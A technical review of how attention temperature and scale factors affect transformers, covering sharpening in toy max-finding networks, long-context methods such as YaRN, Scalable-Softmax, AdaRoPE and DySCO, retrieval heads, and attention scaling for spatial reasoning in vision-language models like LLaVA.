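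Mohsenvand traced these errors to the classes. Within a class, the head's scores rise with priority, but some classes get a small bonus, equivalent to between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the priority range, depending on the network. With 16 items, this bonus rarely changes the order, so training does little to remove it. With 4,096 items, it can lift an item past roughly 8 to 25 others that have higher priorities. A simulation based only on these bonuses predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy with 4,096 items to within half a point on average. The retrained networks did worse than the originals, by up to 18.5 points at some sizes, so the 36.3% may not apply to the originals. The bonuses are still a plausible reason why sharpening helps the originals so little.

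In one case from the same paper, sharpening alone removes nearly all the errors. Mohsenvand had trained networks on the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each of their attributes is the same on all three or different on all three. Each network must decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand, which it does by attending to pairs of cards. The networks trained with 8 cards on the table, which make 28 pairs. With 364 cards, which make 66,066 pairs, accuracy fell to 72.0%. Multiplying the trained networks' logits by 2, 4 and 8 raised it to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%.

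These networks had mostly kept the right ranking, and their attention had only become less concentrated. A pair of cards either completes a set or doesn't, so adding cards doesn't keep narrowing the gap between the right item and its nearest competitor, as adding priorities does. Increasing c is therefore a useful test when a head's job is known. If accuracy approaches 100%, the ranking was right, and if it levels off well below that, the ranking needs correcting.

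Veličković and colleagues warn that sharpening to zero temperature can also lower accuracy, because when the wrong item has the highest logit, the right item contributes nothing to the output. At a moderate temperature the right item still contributes, and the feedforward network that follows may be able to pick it out. Mohsenvand's result does not refute this, because at 4,096 items the retrained network was close to guessing and had few right answers to lose. Sharpening could lower accuracy overall at sizes where the unedited network is still mostly right.

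Changing the head before training works much better than sharpening it afterwards. In experiments by Vasylenko and colleagues, a head with ordinary softmax scored 54.4% at 1,024 items, close to the original result. The same head trained at a temperature of 0.0004, about 28,000 times lower than usual, scored 71.4%. During training, misranking two close items increases the loss more when the head is sharp, which probably makes the keys' order more accurate. The best result, 85.9%, came from an attention function that can give items zero weight, with a scale factor that grows with the size of the set.

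Normalising the head's output after averaging can also reduce some of the loss, without changing the attention weights. Averaging over many items tends to shrink the output because their values partly cancel. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) trained 100 versions of the network and found that this normalisation tended to give higher accuracy, especially on larger sets. So a weak output can be part of the problem, as well as spread-out attention.

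### From one head to a whole language model

Veličković and colleagues also tried adaptive temperature in Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which language models carry out thirty textbook algorithms, such as sorting a list, on inputs written as text. They report that applying the fitted curve to every head of a model already fine-tuned on these tasks did not work well, but they give no figures.

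Their explanation is that the inputs contain decimal numbers, which often take up several tokens. A head that reads a number has to attend to all of them, so the right entropy is well above zero. Suppose a number has five tokens, with logits that fall from 2 to 1 in equal steps. The first token gets 31% of the weight and the last gets 11%. The entropy is 1.55, so the method applies a c of about 1.9, which changes these shares to 41% and 6%. The head was already working correctly, and the edit weakens its reading of the last digit.

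Fitting a new curve for Gemma would have been much harder, because the original fit relied on knowing the right item in every example. For Gemma, the researchers would have had to find out what each relevant head does and whether the model's answers depend on it, which they judged to be a separate research project.

Instead, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B with adaptive temperature in every head and kept it on during testing, using the same curve as before. On nearly all thirty algorithms, this model did better than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the links with the smallest total weight that connect a network. The researchers suggest that the long inputs for these algorithms fall outside the range for which the curve was fitted. Long inputs also allow entropies above 6, where the curve stops sharpening.

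The improvement shows that a model can learn to use this rule well. Fine-tuning also changed the queries and keys to suit the rule, so the improvement does not show that Gemma's original heads were too flat.

Entropy was a good guide in the one-head network because only one item was ever correct, so spread-out attention always meant that something had gone wrong. In a language model, a head's attention may be spread out because it has dispersed or because the head's task requires several tokens. A head with low entropy may be attending to the right token or to an attention sink. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so choosing a scale factor for a trained head requires knowing what the head does.

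## One scale factor for a whole language model in long contexts

Developers of language models nevertheless apply one scale factor to every head, usually so that a model can handle texts longer than those it was trained on. The factor is meant to counter the dispersion of attention in longer texts.

### Why the factor grows with the logarithm of the length

Suppose a head has to find one token among n, and the target's logit is higher than every other token's by d. (In this section d is a gap between logits, not the key dimension.) The target's weight is

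1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−c·d))

With a lead of 10 and c = 1, the target gets a weight of 0.40 among 32,768 tokens and 0.14 among 131,072. The head still ranks the target first by the same margin, but four times as many other tokens each take a tiny share of the weight. At c = 1.30 the target's weight in the longer text rises to 0.77.

To keep half the weight on the target, c·d must equal ln(n − 1), so c must grow slowly, like log n. A head with a lead of d = 10 needs a c of 1.04 at 32,768 tokens, 1.18 at 131,072 and 1.38 at a million. A head with a lead of 5 needs twice these values.

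A more modest aim is to keep the target's weight the same when the text becomes r times longer. This requires c = 1 + ln(r)/d, so heads with different leads d still need different factors. As in the search for the largest item, the formula holds only if the lead stays the same, and a longer text may well contain closer competitors, such as a second document on the same subject.

### YaRN's factor

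*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used method for extending a model's context. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, recommend it for going from 32K to 128K tokens. It combines two changes. The first is to rotary encoding, which rotates each pair of dimensions in the queries and keys at its own speed. The slowest pairs don't complete a full turn within the training length, so a longer text would take them to angles that never occurred in training. If the context grows by a factor r, YaRN rotates these pairs r times more slowly. It doesn't change the fastest pairs, because they encode the order of nearby tokens, and it slows the pairs in between by an intermediate amount.

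The second change is the scale factor. YaRN multiplies the queries and the keys by the same number,

√c = 1 + 0.1·ln(r)

so the logits grow by its square. This gives a c of 1.30 for a fourfold extension, 1.46 for eightfold and 1.81 for thirty-twofold. A reader who takes the published formula for the scale factor itself will get 1.14 instead of 1.30 at r = 4.

Peng and colleagues tried various factors on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without retraining them, and fitted the formula to the factors that gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In a test on 896 documents of 16K tokens, the best factor was about the same for most documents and at most positions within them. The formula also worked fairly well for Llama 2.

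Setting YaRN's c equal to 1 + ln(r)/d and solving for d gives the target's lead at which YaRN exactly offsets the extra length. This lead is between 4 and 5 for extensions between twofold and thirty-twofold. Heads whose target has a larger lead become sharper than they were at the original length, and heads whose target has a smaller lead become more diffuse.

YaRN had lower perplexity on long documents than the same rotary change without the scale factor, both with and without fine-tuning, which is evidence that the scale factor itself helps. On standard tests with short texts, the results for a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B were mixed. Adding the scale factor lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 32.7 to 30.0, but raised it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 33.4 to 35.1. Two other scores changed by less than a point.

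Basic YaRN uses the same c for every text, so it sharpens attention as much for a fifty-word question as for a book. Peng and colleagues also describe a dynamic version that recalculates r as the text grows and leaves the model unchanged until the text exceeds the model's original context length.

### Training a model with the factor

A model can also be trained with a length-dependent factor from the start. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) first trained a 162-million-parameter model with a separate learned factor for each context size from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned factors closely followed a logarithmic curve plus a constant. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies the logits by s·ln n, where n is the number of tokens the query can attend to and each head learns its own s.

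Substituting c = s·ln n into the formula above turns exp(−c·d) into n^(−s·d). As n grows, a target gets nearly all the weight if its lead exceeds 1/s and almost none if its lead is smaller. With s = 0.43, for example, this threshold is about 2.3 at any length.

Nakanishi trained models on sequences of 1,024 tokens, slowed the rotary encoding, and tested them on much longer texts without further training. The models had to recall a seven-digit number hidden in the text. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the model with Scalable-Softmax still retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length. Some of this advantage may come from coping better with the altered rotary encoding, because that change hurt the ordinary model even on short texts.

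Switching an already trained model to Scalable-Softmax also helped it retrieve numbers, but much less, and raised its prediction error on short texts. This may be because the switch flattened attention at the start of every text, where the model had worked well. Nakanishi set s to 0.168 so that the average factor during training would have been 1. With that setting, the factor is below 1 for queries with fewer than about 385 tokens to attend to, and at 50 tokens it is 0.66.

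In two variants, training loss was a poor guide to performance on long texts. In one, Nakanishi fixed s at 1, which barely changed the loss but made retrieval noticeably worse. A head can still learn any overall sharpness through its query weights, so fixing s must have affected how training proceeds, not what the head can compute. In the other, each head could add a constant to s·ln n. This variant had the lowest training loss of all but was worse at retrieval in long texts than the version without the constant.

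### How fast should the factor grow?

Too little sharpening blurs a text's tokens together, but too much can stop them from exchanging information. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that log n is the boundary between these two failures in a simplified attention layer. In this layer, each token's query, key and value are the same vector, scaled to length 1. Any two different tokens have a dot product of ρ, and each token has a dot product of 1 with itself, so every token matches itself best, by a margin of 1 − ρ.

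If the factor is γ·ln n, the threshold is γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ = 0.5. Below the threshold, each token in a very long text averages over all the others, so the outputs all point in the same direction, and the training signal that passes back through attention vanishes. If γ is above the threshold, each token attends only to itself and comes out unchanged. At the threshold, half the weight stays on the token itself, and for ρ = 0.5 attention raises the similarity between two tokens from 0.5 to 0.8. Adding each token's old vector to the output, as real transformers do, weakens the collapse in direction but doesn't change the threshold.

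When the similarities vary within a range, the threshold widens into a band. Chen and colleagues show that within this band, under a further assumption about how similar the tokens are, each token attends to a small group of its closest matches. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) similarly describes attention at this scale as concentrating on a bounded number of tokens, with the choice of tokens still depending on the content.

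The danger of too much sharpening comes partly from the model's design, in which a token's best match is itself. A token that attends only to its best match therefore takes in no information from other tokens. In a head whose best match is elsewhere in the text, even extremely sharp attention still brings in information.

The logarithmic factor also depends on the top token's lead staying the same as the text gets longer. Chen and colleagues show that if the logits are independent random numbers from a bell curve, the right factor grows only like √log n. The highest of n such numbers rises like √(2·ln n), so the top token's lead over the average token grows with the length of the text, and the factor doesn't need to grow as much.

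Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain both results with one rule. Count the tokens whose logits lie within t of the highest, including the highest itself, and call the count N(t). The critical scale factor is the largest value of

ln N(t) / t

over all gaps t above zero. If all the other tokens trail by d, this gives ln(n)/d, as before. Now suppose that 100 tokens trail by 0.5 and another 100,000 trail by 10. The distant tokens call for a factor of only 1.15, but the 100 close ones call for 9.2. At 1.15, the top token would get less than 2% of the weight. A handful of close rivals can thus matter more than a hundred thousand irrelevant tokens, and no formula based on length alone can take them into account.

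Hayase and Karakida then tested how fast the factor should grow in practice, writing it as a constant times (ln n)^ξ. For Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, perplexity was lowest with ξ between 2 and 2.5, whereas the model's own rule uses 1. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a learned factor, they got a ξ of 0.4 to 0.5. This conflicts with Nakanishi's result less than it seems to, because Nakanishi's curve added a constant to the logarithm and theirs did not. Fitting a logarithm plus a positive constant with their formula gives a ξ below 1.

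Over the range in which people use YaRN, its factor c grows almost linearly with log n. For a 32-fold extension, c is 1 + 0.69 + 0.12, and only the last term comes from the squared logarithm. Theorists class the rule as (log n)² because it squares a logarithm, but that describes its growth in the limit of extremely long texts.

### Heads with different jobs need different factors

All these rules adjust every head for length in the same way, except Scalable-Softmax, where each head learns its own s. In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the same adjustment cannot suit every head. They measure how many tokens a head effectively attends to by dividing 1 by the sum of its squared attention weights. The result is 1 if all the weight is on one token and n if the weight is spread equally over n tokens. In Llama 3 8B, one head in the first layer effectively attends to a few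 hundred tokens, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. A head in layer 29 effectively attends to only one or two tokens at every length.

A head that retrieves one item needs strong sharpening to keep this number low and constant as the text grows. But if a head gathers information from the whole text, its attention should disperse so that the number grows with the text. Sharpening would make that head ignore part of the text.

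AdaRoPE gives each head its own rotary speeds and its own scale factor,

c = (1/τ)·[ln(1 + L/L₀)]^γ

where L is the text's length and L₀ a reference length, which also replaces L in shorter texts. Each head learns τ, which sets its overall sharpness, and γ, which sets how fast it sharpens with length. In models trained from scratch, the average γ was largest in the first layer and settled at about 0.1 in most later ones. At γ = 0.1, going from the reference length to eight times that length raises c by only 12%.

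Wang and colleagues also used the method to extend Llama 3 8B from 8K to 64K tokens. They froze the model's weights and trained only the new settings on 100 books. On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, the extended model scored 51.9 at 64K tokens, compared with 12.8 for YaRN. At 8K tokens it scored 82.1, almost the same as the original model's 82.4, while YaRN scored 75.8.

Most of this difference may have little to do with sharpness, because AdaRoPE also changes the rotary speeds. A test on a smaller model, SmolLM2 1.7B, gives a better idea of what the scale factors contribute, because it kept YaRN's rotary speeds and trained only the scale factors. The scores were 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than YaRN's.

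| RULER score, SmolLM2 1.7B | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 24.7 | 18.4 | 14.6 | 11.5 |
| YaRN's rotary speeds, learned scale factor for each head | 27.9 | 20.4 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| Full AdaRoPE | 30.1 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 15.8 |

This small gain doesn't prove that heads need different factors, since a single factor trained for the whole model might have produced some of it. All three versions also scored far below the original model's 48.5 at 8K, a length the original could already handle.

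### Retrieval heads

The case for sharpening is strongest for heads that retrieve a particular passage. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, located these heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was the same token the model was writing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. Across four model families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero.

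These heads exist before anyone extends a model's context. After developers trained Llama 2 7B further to read 80K tokens instead of 4K, mostly the same heads did the retrieving. The heads' scores correlated above 0.8 between related models and below 0.1 between models from different families.

Masking retrieval heads showed that models depend on them. With 50 masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%, while masking random heads did much less damage. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the masked model fluently recommended going to the beach. Masking retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which a model keeps referring back to the question and its own earlier steps, but had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

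Sharpening cannot fix all of these models' failures. When an unmasked model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink, and a larger c would have put more weight on that token.

### DySCO: sharpening everything or boosting a few tokens

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, tested how well these heads rank passages and what happens when the heads' ranking guides the rest of the model. Their main diagnostic task, Path Traversal, gives the model a long list of one-way connections between cities, where each city leads to exactly one other. The model has to write out a route of four connections, so it must look up one line in the list at every step. The list has about 250 connections at 4K tokens and 2,000 at 32K.

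Qwen3-8B finds the next connection more than 90% of the time in short lists but only about 20% of the time at 32K tokens. Ye and colleagues looked at 16 retrieval heads. They chose them by how much attention each head moves from a question to the document that answers it, which is a broader criterion than copying. Even at 32K, these heads usually ranked the right connection among the top 5%, but the total weight they gave it fell sharply, along with the model's accuracy. Random heads gave it far less weight and ranked it lower as the list grew.

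This fits the idea that the heads still find the right line and that dilution weakens the signal. But the ranking may also have deteriorated. The top 5% is about 12 lines when there are 250 connections and 100 lines when there are 2,000, so a line could drop from 10th place to 90th and still be in the top 5%.

DySCO, short for dynamic attention-scaling decoding, uses the retrieval heads to pick out tokens and then boosts those tokens everywhere. It processes the prompt normally and takes three extra steps for each token it generates:

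1. It runs the model up to the middle layers, where the retrieval heads are, and averages their attention weights to get a relevance score for each token. To smooth the scores, it adds 60% of the new value to 40% of the previous one.
2. It selects the highest-scoring tokens until they account for 95% or 97.5% of the total relevance, up to a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds log β to the logits of the selected tokens in every head and layer, then runs the full model to choose the next token. The usual β is 2, or 2.5 for Qwen3 models with YaRN.

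The last step adds a bias to the selected tokens' logits rather than scaling them, despite its name. With β = 2, it doubles those tokens' weights relative to all the others. Their share of a head's attention would rise from 1% to almost 2%, or from 20% to 33%.

Ye and colleagues compared DySCO with dividing every logit in the model by the same temperature. For both Qwen3 models in the table below, that temperature was 0.975, which is equivalent to a c of only 1.026.

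| Path Traversal score | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| with uniform sharpening | 59 | 46 | 25 | 2 |
| with DySCO | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| with uniform sharpening | 82 | 68 | 40 | 19 |
| with DySCO | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

At 16K tokens, uniform sharpening raised the smaller model's score from 19 to 25, while DySCO raised it to 33. At 32K, uniform sharpening lowered the larger model's score from 21 to 19, while DySCO raised it to 33. Neither method restored the smaller model's performance at 32K, where it had almost completely failed.

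Two controls on Qwen3-8B show that DySCO's gain depends on boosting the tokens that matter at each step. When 16 random heads chose the tokens, the score at 16K was 20, barely above the unmodified model's 19. When the retrieval heads chose the tokens only at the start and DySCO boosted those same tokens throughout, the score was 23. The line that matters changes with every step of the route, so a fixed choice soon goes out of date. Uniform sharpening did slightly better than both controls, perhaps because it follows each head's current ranking at every step.

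The same order held on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents. With step-by-step reasoning at 64K tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 43.4 unmodified, 47.0 with random heads making the choice, 47.5 with a fixed choice and 51.2 with full DySCO. Without step-by-step reasoning, DySCO slightly lowered performance, which makes sense if retrieval heads matter most when a model has to retrieve information repeatedly.

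Even a slight sharpening of every head recovered some of the lost accuracy, so dilution is part of the failure. But scaling and DySCO differed in strength as well as in kind. For a token with a lead of 10, a c of 1.026 raises its weight relative to its competitors by 29%, while DySCO doubles the weight of a selected token relative to the unselected ones. Doubling the relative weight of a token with that lead by scaling would take a c of about 1.07.

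Ye and colleagues tried stronger sharpening, up to a c of 1.18, on a separate synthetic task they used for tuning, but the mildest setting worked best there for both of these Qwen models. A stronger setting might still have suited Path Traversal better. The main text says they tuned the temperature for each context length, while the appendix gives one value per model.

The drawback of sharpening every head is clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, where it helped on one task and hurt on another. The model's best temperature on the tuning task was 0.9, a scale factor c of 1.11. At 128K tokens, this temperature raised its score from 46 to 51 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but lowered its score from 61 to 56 on a multiple-choice test about long texts. DySCO raised both scores, to 52 and 62.

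Sharpening only the 16 retrieval heads would help explain DySCO's advantage. If this worked as well as DySCO, the main problem would be dilution in those heads. Otherwise, most of the gain would have to come from passing their choice of tokens on to other heads, which may rank the text quite differently.

### When flatter attention works better

Sharper attention isn't always better in long contexts. A model doing in-context learning works out a task from examples in its prompt, and when those examples are unreliable, it can be better to draw on many of them. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) derives the best temperature for a simple version of this problem.

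Each example in their model is a list of numbers x and a label y, where y is a weighted sum of the numbers plus random noise. The weights differ from prompt to prompt, so the transformer has to infer them from the examples in the prompt to label a new x. The derivation assumes that all the data are normally distributed and that the number of examples and the length of x are both large. The transformer has no feedforward layers and uses an approximation to softmax. Its parameters roughly reproduce the best statistical method for the training data, and the goal is to find how to adjust c when the test data are different.

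The average squared error turns out to be a parabola in c:

error = P·c² − Q·c + constant

P and Q depend on the model's parameters and the test data. The minimum is at c = Q/(2P). In the simplest case, the inputs and weights have variance 1 in training, and in testing the inputs have variance a, the weights variance b and the noise variance σ². With k numbers in each x and a prompt of l examples, the best factor is approximately

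c = 1 / (a + (σ²/b + a·k)/l)

Doubling the variance of the inputs halves the best c. Noise also lowers it, but mostly when there are few examples. For inputs of 50 numbers, with a and b equal to 1, raising the noise variance from almost zero to 25 lowers the best c from 0.50 to 0.40 when there are 50 examples. With 5,000 examples, the best c stays at about 0.99.

In this model, the best c rises with the number of examples but levels off at 1/a instead of growing like log n. This is because every example carries some information about the answer, so there is no single target for the others to dilute. The constant in the error formula is also the error of always predicting zero, so the prediction is proportional to c. Inputs with a larger variance make the prediction too large, and a smaller c corrects this. Correcting the prediction's size is a different benefit from choosing better examples,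 and the theory gives little information about heads whose attention is already concentrated on a few tokens.

Demir and Doğan found the same tendency in Llama 2 7B, a model with ordinary softmax and many layers. They gave it science questions preceded by worked examples, some with plausible but wrong answers, and changed the attention temperature of every layer by the same factor. Adjusting the temperature improved accuracy, and the best setting gave flatter attention as the number of wrong answers in the examples rose.

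To predict that setting without a search, they propose a temperature proportional to the variance of the logits divided by their mean. However, adding a constant to every logit changes the mean but not the attention weights. The rule would give logits of 2, 1 and 0 a temperature eleven times as high as logits of 12, 11 and 10, even though both sets produce the same attention weights. It can therefore work only where the model's logits happen to have a meaningful average level.

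## Sharper and flatter image attention in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. An image encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connecting network then converts these vectors into tokens that a language model can process alongside the question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, produces 576 tokens per image, so even a short question comes with a fairly long context, most of which is irrelevant to the answer.

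Two studies changed how sharply vision-language models attend. One scaled a single token's attention to the image in every head and layer, which doubled a model's accuracy on one test. The other scaled attention only in a few heads that take part in counting, and this had almost no effect.

### One factor for the whole image

Vision-language models often name the objects in a picture correctly but get their arrangement wrong. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*. Most of their questions come from the WhatsUp benchmark. Its Controlled A images show one object to the left of, to the right of, on or under another, such as a chair. Controlled B has "in front" and "behind" instead of "on" and "under". Both sets are photographs of objects arranged for the purpose, although Chen and colleagues call them synthetic.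 WhatsUp also has questions about everyday photographs from two large collections, COCO and Visual Genome. Some are about where one object is in the picture, and others are about where two objects are relative to each other.

Raising attention to the whole image made LLaVA-1.5 less accurate, even though the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, gives surprisingly little attention to the image. As Chen and colleagues increased the strength of this edit from 1.0 (no change) to 2.0, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on Controlled A and from 73.1% to 70.9% on Controlled B.

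Where the attention fell within the image seemed to matter more. The researchers marked the objects with an automatic detector and measured how much each layer's attention overlapped with them. In layer 17, a randomly chosen correct answer on Controlled A had greater overlap than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 95% of the time. In the first layer, this happened 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

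This is only a correlation, and the layout of the photographs may explain part of it. The model does much better on "left" and "right" than on "on" and "under", so its correct answers come mostly from photographs where the objects are side by side. If attention overlaps more with the objects in those photographs, overlap will predict correct answers even if it doesn't cause them.

The edit, ScalingVis, multiplies the last token's logits for all image tokens by c and leaves its logits for text tokens unchanged. It uses the same c in every head and layer, chosen from 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. (Chen and colleagues call c a temperature, though a temperature usually divides the logits.) The idea is that sharpening helps when attention is roughly right but imprecise, and flattening helps when attention is in the wrong place, because it gives other regions more attention.

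In the maps that Chen and colleagues show for layer 17, the model's focus moved when they flattened attention and stayed roughly where it was when they sharpened it. Flattening a head can't by itself move its peak to a different patch, but edits in earlier layers can change the last token's query, and the peak of an average over heads can move even if each head keeps its own peak.

A second method, AdaptVis, flattens or sharpens attention for each question depending on the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigns to its answer. AdaptVis uses a c below 1 (flattening) when confidence is below a threshold, and a c above 1 (sharpening) otherwise. Chen and colleagues chose this signal because confidence was higher for "left" and "right", where sharpening helped, than for the other relations, where flattening helped.

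| Accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | Fixed c | Adaptive c | LLaVA-1.6 | Fixed c | Adaptive c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled A | 60.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| Controlled B | 73.1 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| COCO, one object | 53.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
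| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 17.2 |

On Controlled A, one fixed factor raised LLaVA-1.6 from 48.2% to 97.0%. LLaVA-1.5 gained only 4.2 points from a fixed factor but 24.6 from the adaptive method. The gains on COCO were much smaller, between 0.6 and 5.9 points. On VSR, another benchmark of spatial relations, the adaptive method added 2.6 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 3.9 for LLaVA-1.6. In the latest revision of the paper, from October 2025, the largest reported gain is still 50 points, from the adaptive method with LLaVA-1.6 on Controlled A. The text of an earlier version gave the largest gain from a fixed factor as 37.2 points, but the table in that version shows 48.8.

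The 97.0% is good evidence that LLaVA-1.6 already had the information it needed but did not use it. Its original 48.2% is about what a model would score if it could tell left from right but never recognised "on" or "under". Neither unedited model got all four arrangements of the same two objects right. An edit that only made the model more likely to answer "on" or "under" would gain points on those photographs but lose them on the others, so it could not reach 97% on a test where all four answers are common.

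It is less clear why sharpening suits some images and flattening others. The best fixed factor was always above 1 on the everyday photographs, but it was below 1 on the staged ones in three of the four combinations of model and image set. Chen and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. They argue that because the LLaVA models were trained on COCO images, their attention on those images is mostly right and only needs to be more precise. But LLaVA-1.5 is less accurate on COCO than on either staged set, which is hard to reconcile with its attention on COCO being mostly right.

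The gains also depend on tuning. For each image set, the researchers chose the factors and the threshold on a random 20% of the images and tested on the rest. They also tried a single setting for four image sets, with a c of 0.5 below a confidence of 0.3 and 1.2 above it. LLaVA-1.5 then stayed at 60.3% on Controlled A, gained 3.4 points on Controlled B, and gained about one point or less on COCO. The 24.6-point gain therefore requires labelled examples from the same distribution as the test images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best values change with the images and the prompt.

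### What else changes when only the image is scaled

Because ScalingVis leaves the text logits alone, it changes both how attention is divided among the image tokens and how much attention the image gets in total.

Suppose two image tokens have logits of −1 and −2 and one text token has a logit of 0. The image tokens together receive 0.33 of the attention weight. Doubling their logits to −2 and −4, which is meant to focus the model on the right part of the image, reduces their share to 0.13.

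Now add 3 to all three logits. The original weights don't change, but doubling the image logits now raises the image's share to 0.76.

| Edit to the image logits | Image's share (image −1, −2; text 0) | Image's share (image 2, 1; text 3) | First image token's part of the image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 73% |
| Double | 0.13 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Halve | 0.49 | 0.18 | 62% |

The last column applies to both cases because the edit always sharpens or flattens attention within the image as intended. Only the total attention on the image changes in opposite directions between the two cases.

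A short derivation shows what decides the direction. Let s be the image's total share. The odds s/(1 − s) equal the sum of exp(c·aᵢ) over the image tokens divided by the sum of exp(aⱼ) over the text tokens. Only the first sum depends on c, and the derivative of its logarithm is the average image logit, with each image token counted by its part of the image's weight. Calling this average ā_image gives

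ds/dc = s(1 − s)·ā_image

Sharpening therefore increases attention to the image if the average image logit is positive and decreases it if the average is negative. The attention map doesn't show this sign, which can differ between heads. Applying the same factor to all of LLaVA-1.5's heads may thus make some attend to the image more and others less.

An experimenter can separate the two effects by adding a bias to the image logits after scaling them, so that the image's total share of attention stays the same. In the first example, the bias needed after doubling is 1.19. If accuracy still improves, the change in how attention is divided within the image is responsible. The opposite test changes only the image's total share. Chen and colleagues came close to this second test when they raised attention to the whole image, but they don't report lowering it. Since more attention to the image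 made LLaVA-1.5 worse, flattening may have helped partly by reducing the image's total share.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the last token's attention to the image. They distinguish two routes from the image to the answer. On the direct route, the last token itself attends to the image tokens. On the other, the words of the question attend to the image, and the last token then gets the result from them.

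To see which route a model normally uses for spatial relations, the researchers ran it on a photograph and on its mirror image, which swaps left and right. They then copied the internal states of the question's words from one run into the other (activation patching), so that the question tokens and the image tokens supported opposite answers. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model from Alibaba, gave the answer supported by the question tokens in 91% of cases. LLaVA-1.5 showed the same general pattern. But Qwen3-VL-4B relied on the direct route to recognise objects.

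Blocking each route in LLaVA-1.5 confirmed that the model relies much more on the route through the question's words. Blocking attention from the last token to the image lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on Controlled B and 0.9 points on COCO's two-object questions. Blocking attention from the question's words to the image lowered it by 42.4 and 26.1 points, respectively.

ScalingVis and AdaptVis thus edit a direct route that LLaVA-1.5 barely depends on for these questions, yet AdaptVis changed the model's accuracy by up to 24.6 points. Both findings can be right because blocking the route removes its signal and leaves the question tokens to determine the answer, while scaling only changes the signal. The changed signal can then override the route through the question tokens or stop interfering with it.

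Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct route sometimes adds competing noise, because blocking it slightly improved accuracy in several cases. On Visual Genome's one-object questions, blocking it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 4.4 points. Chen and colleagues' best scaling factor raised accuracy on the same kind of question by 6.8 points, so a gain of about that size is possible without aiming attention better.

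Less interference is a poor explanation for the largest gains, though, because blocking the direct route raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on Controlled A by only one point. This comparison is rough, since Salazar and colleagues worded and scored the questions differently from Chen and colleagues. The unedited model scored 29.1% in Salazar's test, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 60.3% in Chen's. That difference is larger than AdaptVis's gain.

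Newer models leave little room for improvement on this test. Qwen3-VL-4B gets 99.5% on Controlled A without any edit. It gets only 76.8% on COCO's two-object questions, which use everyday photographs, but scaling helped LLaVA least on those images.

### Where the spatial information comes from

The case for ScalingVis assumes that a model locates objects by attending to them. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* that information about position is much more widely spread. They studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, mostly with images of three items in a row or column. They typically asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another square.

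They trained a simple linear classifier on the image tokens as they leave the encoder and the connecting network, before the language model processes them. It predicted almost perfectly from an object's tokens whether the object was first, second or third. Tokens from the empty background above and below an object also carried that object's position, so the classifier's predictions divided the whole image into strips.

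The researchers then tested whether the models use these strips. They swapped the position information of the left and right squares, while keeping the colours the same, by substituting tokens from a second image. Swapping only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole strips did. The answer therefore depends on position information in the background as well as in the objects.

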